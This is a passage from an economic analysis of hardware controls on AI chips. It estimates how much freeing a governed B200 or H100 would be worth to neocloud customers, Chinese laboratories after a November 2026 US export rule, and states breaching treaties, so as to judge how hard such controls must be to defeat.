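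A limit on linking lets a chip exchange data at high speed with only a limited number of others, so it can't help to train the largest models but can still run smaller ones for customers. If such chips rent for 20 percent less, or $5.77 an hour, the governed chip is worth $66,800 and the unlocked value is $21,500. Even a developer that needs a large cluster gains no more than this from tampering if it can rent one, because it can instead rent out its restricted chips and put the income towards unrestricted ones. The 20 percent is a guess and may be too high, since SpaceX's price cut in November nearly removed the difference between its prices for small and large customers. If restricted and unrestricted chips rented for the same price, the unlocked value would be zero.

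Under a **reporting duty**, the chip reports how much computing its owner has done, or what kind of data went into a model, but every hour remains usable. If the paperwork costs 1 percent of the rent, the governed chip is worth $87,200 and freeing it saves $1,100.

The last column of the table gives the freed chip's value as $38,700, assuming that the holder sells the freed hours at the interruptible price.

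| Control | Worth with control working | Unlocked value, own use | Unlocked value, resale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence, refused | $0 | $88,300 | $38,700 |
| Location check, chip can return | $79,400 | $8,900 | −$40,700 |
| Limit on linking | $66,800 | $21,500 | −$28,100 |
| Reporting duty | $87,200 | $1,100 | −$48,500 |

For the refused licence, the rental price determines nearly all of the unlocked value. If rents doubled, the unlocked value for own use would rise by $107,700, compared with only $1,100 under the reporting duty, where the owner can already use every hour. Someone who frees a chip to escape a reporting duty wants to do something that a regulator would punish or stop, and the value of that is unrelated to the hourly rental price. The negative figures mean that someone who only wants to sell computing would do better to leave the control in place and rent the chip out lawfully.

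The value of freeing a chip depends as much on who holds it as on the control. A licensed B200 is already worth the full $88,300 to a company that routinely gets licences, so the company has no reason to tamper with it, even where a thief would have a strong one. If the company expects the regulator to stop issuing licences in a year, being able to free the chip at that point would be worth $54,700 today, the value of the last two years' earnings. It would still have good reason to wait until then, because in the meantime it earns the same without taking any risk.

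### When a failed attempt destroys a working chip

Some proposed controls would make failure expensive. The enclosure that Petrie and colleagues propose could blow tiny fuses inside a chip when it detects tampering, which would ruin the chip for good. Petrie's embedded off-switches sit right next to circuits that the chip needs, so that interfering with one risks damaging the other. For a chip that was earning money under its control, the attacker has to count those earnings as a loss. Compared with leaving the chips alone, the profit is

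N × (s × V − W − c) − F

where W is what each chip is worth with its control working and the other letters mean the same as before. The attacker gives up W on every chip but gets V only on those that survive.

With the earlier illustrative figures of 80 percent success and $2,000 per chip, and with the holder using the freed hours, the results are:

| Control | Gain per chip, before F | Success rate needed to cover W and c |
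|---|---|---|
| Licence, refused | $68,600 | 2 percent |
| Location check, chip can return | −$10,800 | 92 percent |
| Limit on linking | $1,800 | 78 percent |
| Reporting duty | −$18,600 | Over 100 percent |

The limit on linking changes the most. With one chip in five destroyed, 10,000 chips under this limit would contribute only about $18 million towards development, even though its unlocked value of $21,500 seems to leave room for a profitable attack. Chips without a licence would contribute $686 million. If failed attempts left the chips working, the $18 million would be $152 million, so the risk of destruction removes almost nine-tenths of the payoff.

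The risk of destroying the chip deters tampering much less when the chip has no licence, because a locked chip is already worth as little to a thief as a dead one, apart from the chance to try again. A self-destruct mechanism therefore deters owners whose chips are still earning money more than it deters thieves, even though no inspector will visit the thieves.

Under the reporting duty, even an attacker who never failed would lose money at market prices. If 80 percent of attempts succeeded, secrecy would have to be worth at least $23,200 per chip, or about $1.55 per busy hour, before any money was left for development. A company might value secrecy that highly for one forbidden project. But Petrie and Aarne expect a company evading domestic rules to tamper physically with only a few chips, which it could plausibly report as lost. The gains from so few chips can't cover the cost of an expensive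 attack.

### Adjusting the market price

In principle, the market price can still serve as the measure, with adjustments. An analyst would subtract repair costs, the discount for an unreliable seller, and whatever the chip earns while governed (W), then add a premium for secrecy. Subtracting W is often the easiest part, because a governed chip that still works has a market rent of its own. The accuracy of the other adjustments depends on how good the evidence for them is.

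The discount for interruptible capacity has the best evidence because Sarı calculates it from matched prices at many providers, but it is only a proxy for the discount an illicit seller would have to offer. The repair figures are 2025 quotes from two Chinese companies, which come to between $0.08 and $0.16 an hour when spread over the 18,400 hours an H100 is busy in three years. The $6,400 for a network and storage comes to about $0.35 an hour and is based on one model's assumption. After the full repair, network and storage costs are subtracted, an H100 is worth about $23,900 to a holder who uses it, still twice what a reseller could expect.

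Missed updates and secrecy are harder to price. The effect of missed updates depends on how fast software changes, and in three years it may be small. Rental indexes don't capture the value of secrecy, because the providers they cover can see who their customers are and cut them off. Black-market chip prices presumably include a premium for secrecy, but they also include one for chips that buyers can't get any other way. The adjustments that can be based on data therefore all lower the estimate, while the adjustment for secrecy, which would raise it, has to be a guess. As a result, an adjusted market price will tend to understate what an hour on a freed chip is worth to the users who most want secrecy.

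## When the market price understates what a freed chip is worth to its user

Some users would value a freed chip above its market rent even if they had nothing to hide, because they can't rent the computing they want. The assumption behind the replacement argument, that users can rent it, is fair for a neocloud's ordinary customers and was roughly right for Chinese AI laboratories until November 2026. It was never a good assumption for a government with a secret weapons programme.

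### Why the price reflects the last buyer

Suppose six users each want one accelerator-hour. The hour is worth $60 to one and $25, $14, $9, $7 and $5 to the others, and providers have five hours to sell. At any price above $7, at least one hour goes unsold. At $5 or less, all six users want an hour and there aren't enough. The price will therefore settle at about $7, and the user who values the hour at $5 will go without.

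At that price, five customers pay a total of $35 for hours that are worth a total of $115 to them. The price would be the same if the most valuable job were worth $600 instead of $60. It reflects what the last buyer would pay for the last hour, so we can learn almost nothing from it about how much the other buyers gain.

This alone doesn't undermine the replacement argument, because the user with the $60 job can rent for $7, so a freed chip saves it only $7. But suppose a law stops that user from renting. The five hours go to the other five users, the price drops to $5, and the excluded user would still pay up to $60. Excluding a buyer therefore lowers the market price while raising what that buyer gains from tampering.

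Most users' gain in the real market is hard to establish. SemiAnalysis argued in early 2026 that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rents could rise a long way before customers cut back. If a B200 rented at $7.21 an hour returned that much, an hour's output would be worth $36 to $72. On the assumptions behind the $88,300 valuation of a freed B200, each extra dollar of hourly value adds about $14,900, so the chip would be worth between $519,000 and $1.06 million to a user who had no other way to get the computing.

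The evidence for that return is thin. It comes mainly from SemiAnalysis's own work with AI tools, which used billions of tokens in one week at about $5 per million. The firm gave no measurement of the time it saved, and it earns money by arranging rentals. The return is also on money spent on tokens, and chip rent is only part of what a token costs.

A high average return is also weak evidence of how customers would react to a higher price. The five customers in the example get an average of 3.3 times what they pay, yet two of them would leave if the price rose from $7 to $10. SemiAnalysis's conclusion requires most customers to have high returns, but a few customers with enormous returns would produce the same average. Rents kept rising until the autumn, so SemiAnalysis was right that customers could bear higher prices. But even a tenfold return doesn't change the payoff from tampering for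 an attacker who can rent.

New customers can't rent at the posted price once the chips have sold out, as on-demand H100s did in early 2026. If a provider in the example posted a price of $5 and served customers in order of arrival, the user with the $60 job might come last and get nothing. A freed chip would then be worth up to $60 an hour to that user, rather than $5. The user could offer another customer more than $5 to give up an hour, and some renters did sublet parts of their clusters that spring. This may work for a few dozen chips, but someone who wants 10,000 chips linked together may have to wait for a new data centre, however much they offer.

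### The shadow price

The right measure for a user who can't buy freely is the shadow price, the most they would pay for one more accelerator-hour. Let v(h) be the value of an extra hour to a user who already has h hours. A user who can rent freely at price p keeps renting until v(h) = p, so their shadow price equals the market price. A user limited to fewer hours, H, has a shadow price of v(H), which is higher than p.

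In an invented example, a laboratory values its first hour of computing in a year at $40, and the value of each further hour falls by $3 for every million hours it already has. At a market price of $7 an hour, it would rent 11 million hours. If the law limits it to 4 million, the next hour is worth $40 − $3 × 4 = $28 to the laboratory, four times the market price.

If the laboratory can get equivalent computing elsewhere for $15 an hour, it will buy about 4.3 million hours there, and its shadow price falls to $15. In general, the shadow price is the smaller of the value of the next hour and its cost from the cheapest source still available to the buyer.

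The shadow price is the value of one more hour, so it overstates the value of a large batch. About 1,140 freed B200s, busy 70 percent of the time, would give the laboratory 7 million more hours a year. If it has no other source of hours, the first of these is worth $28, the last $7, and the average $17.50. Multiplying all 7 million by $28 would overestimate the gain by 60 percent.

### Chinese laboratories and the rule of November 2026

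Chinese companies got around American export controls by renting chips they could not lawfully import. Since November 2023, the United States has required a licence to export advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to its offices in another country, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) describes how Chinese companies came to dominate the rental market in South-East Asia, where data centres had the latest American chips. A Chinese laboratory that could rent there had no reason to value a freed chip much above the rent.

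On 15 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, released a rule to close this route, and it took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) said the purpose was to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipping chips.

Under the rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, another arms-embargoed country or Macau. Computing is significant above 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about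 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s or 330 B200s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers chips already abroad if they change hands or their use changes.

The limit seems designed to stop large training runs while allowing smaller jobs. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, nearly three times the limit, since H800s do arithmetic as fast as H100s. On 760 such chips, the same job would take about five months instead of 56 days, and training Meta's Llama 3 would take more than three years.

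Chinese customers have lost more access than the rule requires. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that chip sellers have told neoclouds they won't supply any company that rents even a little capacity to Chinese firms. The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the buyer is American. Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (2026) reports that Nvidia has told partners in Southeast Asia that it is temporarily suspending shipments.

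The full effect will come later, because data centres that were already providing significant computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS is taking comments until 19 January and could still change the rule. BIS also made claims about whether earlier rentals were legal, and Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

The market has moved much as the six-user example would predict. *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that an index from the start-up Liquid Compute put the B300 at $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 on 24 November. Liquid Compute's chief executive, Ronit Jain, attributes the fall to Asian data centres looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. B300 rents inside China rose over roughly the same weeks. The rule can't explain all of the American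 decline, since Jain says prices were already slipping in October and new supply was arriving. But tampering had not become less rewarding for the buyers with the strongest motive, even though the index fell.

### What the lost computing costs the laboratories

Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release about every six months. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If the gap depended only on computing, a doubling would mean that Moonshot gets about half of its computing abroad. The true share could be higher, because laboratories also need time for data, research and testing.

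Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, is already late with a model of about 3 trillion parameters, which it had planned to release in November and now may not release until the first quarter of 2027 or later. But The Business Times reports that the delay began partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation, or training a model on the answers of a more capable one. Freed chips would not solve that problem. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, likewise attributes a lag that could reach nine months to export controls, the state of China's own chips and the distillation crackdown.

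This evidence supports only a rough estimate of the price per hour. If releasing a new model six months sooner were worth $300 million to a laboratory and took 10 million more accelerator-hours, the laboratory would pay up to $30 an hour for them. The $300 million and the 10 million hours are both guesses. Halving the value of the earlier release or doubling the hours would lower the price to $15, still about twice the American rent.

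### The cheapest remaining source

A laboratory won't pay more for a freed chip than the same computing would cost it elsewhere, however much it wants more computing. The replacement argument still applies, but the comparison is with the cheapest source still open to the buyer instead of the rental market.

Chinese-made chips are the obvious alternative. According to 方, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance have begun to move their 2027 hardware budgets towards them. Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese chip costs $4 an hour to own and run and does a third of a B200's work. A B200 hour is then worth at most $12 to the laboratory, but only if it can get enough Chinese chips and adapt its software to them.

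Smuggled Nvidia chips provide the best evidence of what barred buyers will pay. In November 2026 sellers in China wanted about $3 million for a server with eight B300s, or $375,000 per chip. On the same assumptions about idle time and interest as before, that comes to about $26 an hour over three years of use, or about $16 over six. Most of this premium predates the new rule, since Downing reported a price of $2.8 million on 9 November. These are asking prices, though, and 方 reports that resellers in Shenzhen told the South China Morning Post that B300 servers had sold out, leaving buyers to settle for H200s, H100s or even A100s. A black-market price can therefore understate what a chip is worth to buyers, just as the list price of a sold-out cloud can.

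Legal sources lower the cap further for some buyers. A US rule published in January (Federal Register, 2026) allows case-by-case licences to export some chips to China if the buyer screens remote users and an independent laboratory tests each shipment. A Chinese company that needs only a few hundred chips can also lawfully rent them abroad if it finds a data centre willing to take the risk. President Trump has said that the United States might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once a newer generation is out. A buyer that believed this would pay less for a freed B200, because the high shadow price would last for only part of the chip's life.

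A regulator can also use the cap to judge how strong a control needs to be. If an uncontrolled smuggled chip costs $375,000, there is no point in building a control that costs $1 million per chip to defeat, because buyers will get smuggled chips instead. But smugglers today sell chips with no built-in controls. Once most new chips have them, uncontrolled chips will become older and scarcer, and the cap will rise.

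Other restrictions also raise the value of a freed chip. Before 19 November, a Chinese laboratory could instead rent a chip in Malaysia for about $7 to $8 an hour. Closing that route may slow the laboratory down, but it also makes a freed chip more valuable, so chips with built-in controls would have to withstand a more determined attacker. An analyst who assesses a control on its own, using the rent from before the rule, will miss this. Restrictions can also lower a freed chip's value for a while. Stan cites a claim by the company GPU Mart that the rule set off a surge in B300 sales, and if some of those chips reach China, smuggled chips will become cheaper.

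### The hours that finish a training run

The last chips a laboratory needs for a large training run can be worth far more than its average chip. Suppose a model like DeepSeek's V3, which takes 2.75 million accelerator-hours, will be worth $100 million if it is ready by a fixed date and nothing otherwise. The average hour is then worth $36. But if the laboratory already has 2.5 million hours and can't rent the rest, it needs the missing 250,000 to get the $100 million, so they are worth up to $400 each. About 190 chips could supply them over eight weeks, and the laboratory would pay more than half a million dollars for each.

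Real training runs are rarely so all-or-nothing. The scaling laws that O'Gara and colleagues describe are smooth curves relating a model's performance to the computing, data and parameters that go into it. On those curves, a model trained with 9 percent less computing is only slightly worse, so a laboratory short of computing can train a slightly smaller model or stop a little early. Z.AI says its latest release, built on a model with 750 billion parameters, matches models three or four times as large.

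The laboratory could also take longer to train its model. If DeepSeek had lost a tenth of its 2,048 chips, training V3 would have taken about six days more. If each day of delay cost it $1 million (an invented figure), each lost chip would have been worth about $23 an hour, which is far below $400 but still three times the market price of a B200 hour.

The extreme values therefore depend on deadlines set outside the laboratory. Such a deadline could come from a rival's release date, the end of a funding round, or a treaty that will soon ban large training runs. Delay matters less to a laboratory that is already a year behind and expects to stay there.

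The size of the job also affects how much failures hurt an attacker. The profit formula treats each surviving chip as equally valuable, so an attack that frees 80 percent of its chips earns about 80 percent of the full return. But an attacker that needs 190 chips by a fixed date and gets only 150 may earn nothing from them beyond their resale value. At an 80 percent success rate, it would have to start with about 240 chips, and preferably more. Making an attack unreliable can therefore deter a laboratory with a deadline more than it would deter someone who rents out freed chips one at a time.

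### States that are not after revenue

Some governments would want freed chips for military use or for training that a treaty forbids. They aren't seeking revenue, so the most they would pay depends on their budget, what else they could do with the money, and whether they can get the computing another way. It isn't limited by the rent or by the profit from a commercial model.

Petrie's budget of $1 billion for 10,000 chips, or $100,000 per chip, comes to about $8 per busy hour of a B200 over three years of use, slightly more than the November rent of $7.21. That looks low for a state that has no lawful way to get the computing, because private buyers in China face prices of $375,000 for a smuggled B300. At that price 10,000 chips would cost $3.75 billion, and buying that many would probably drive the price up. A state that would otherwise pay smugglers might therefore spend several times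 Petrie's budget on freeing chips it already had.

A state might also want the chips for a single job. Renting 10,000 B200s around the clock for four months would cost about $210 million at the November price. If the government thought the result was worth $5 billion, each chip-hour would be worth $171 to it. Market rent becomes a poorer measure of a job's value as the job gets shorter.

Such a state may not be short of computing in general, either. It may have hundreds of thousands of governed chips in civilian data centres, all working normally under licences for permitted uses, and it can order their owners to hand them over. It would then lose what those chips earn and have to pay to free them. In return, it could use them for something the licences forbid, a use that has no rental price.

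Much of a freed chip's value to a state depends on what its rivals have. O'Gara and colleagues quote Vladimir Putin's 2017 remark that whichever nation leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". They also warn of a security dilemma, in which parties to an agreement start to break it because they suspect that others are doing so and fear falling behind. Reliable verification would weaken that motive, but it could also make cheating more attractive, because a state that is sure its rivals are complying would gain a bigger lead by cheating.

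This value is hard to estimate with confidence. Petrie avoids the problem by setting a budget for the attacker, which is reasonable because a defender may know more about what a rival can spend than about how much it values a lead in AI. The cost of the state's best alternative is a useful check on that budget. If the state could build its own chips without controls for $3 billion, a budget of $10 billion for tampering would be implausible, however badly it wanted the computing.

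### The attacker's gain and the harm to others

A defender cares mainly about the harm that freed chips could do to others, which determines how much it is worth paying for a control. The attacker's gain is a separate quantity, and it determines how hard the control must be to defeat.

Suppose a criminal group needs 10,000 accelerator-hours to adapt a model for attacks on hospital computers. It expects to collect $2 million in ransom and will cause $200 million of damage (all three figures are invented). If the group can rent B200s at $7.21 an hour, freed chips save it only $72,100. If every provider turns it away, it would pay up to $2 million for freed chips. The $200 million of damage is most of the public's loss, but it doesn't affect the group's decision.

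Confusing the group's gain with the harm it could cause leads to mistakes in both directions. If the group would gain $2 million, a control that costs it $3 million to defeat is strong enough, and designing the control to withstand a $200 million attack would waste money. But a control that adds $300 to the price of each of a million chips, or $300 million in total, is worth paying for if it removes a 1 percent chance of a $30 billion disaster. Comparing that cost with the $2 million gain would make it look far too expensive.

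An attacker's gain can also far exceed the harm done. A start-up that frees stolen B200s to run a chatbot might gain as much as $88,300 per chip while doing little damage beyond the theft. The market price best estimates the gain for attackers like this one, who want money and whom a defender has less reason to fear. They still matter, because a method they develop may later leak to someone more dangerous.

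The distinction nearly disappears when the attacker's purpose is to cause harm. A government that wants better cyberweapons to use against its rivals gains more as the rivals' expected losses grow, so those losses are a rough guide to how much it would spend. O'Gara and colleagues argue that controls on AI chips may need to withstand attackers with the resources of a state.

### Cap and floor for three users

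A freed hour is still worth no more than the market price to anyone free to rent, since they could rent a replacement. Anyone able to resell the hour can get what someone else will pay, minus the cost and risk of selling, so it is worth at least that much to them even if they have no use for it. If a user could both rent and resell at exactly the same price, the hour would be worth that price whatever they planned to do with it.

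| User | Free to rent? | Able to resell? | Worth of a freed chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocloud customer | Yes | Yes, at a discount | B200: $38,700 to $88,300 |
| Barred laboratory | Only in small amounts | Yes, inside China | B300: up to about $375,000 |
| State in breach of a treaty | Not in secret | Not without the risk of exposure | Depends on its budget and alternatives |

For a neocloud's customer, the value of a freed B200 has both an upper and a lower limit. The upper limit applies to using the chip and the lower limit to reselling its hours, though obstacles to resale probably make the true lower limit somewhat lower. The upper limit can fail during a shortage, but only while the customer can't find chips, and large blocks of new capacity were on offer again by late November 2026.

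For a barred laboratory, the American rent no longer caps the value of a freed chip. The $375,000 figure comes from asking prices for smuggled B300s, and cheap Chinese-made chips or a US export licence would bring it down. Even with no large training run in progress, the laboratory would still find a freed chip worth at least roughly the resale value of its hours. That value has probably risen, because the laboratory could rent out spare hours to other Chinese companies that have lost their overseas suppliers.

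The rental price is not a reliable upper or lower limit on what a freed chip is worth to a state secretly breaking a treaty. Renting 10,000 chips would show a cloud company what the state was doing, and selling time on freed chips might also expose it. When secrecy doesn't matter, the rental price is still an upper limit. For example, an American ally that wants to train a model for its own armed forces can usually rent the chips openly, so tampering would save it no more than the rent.
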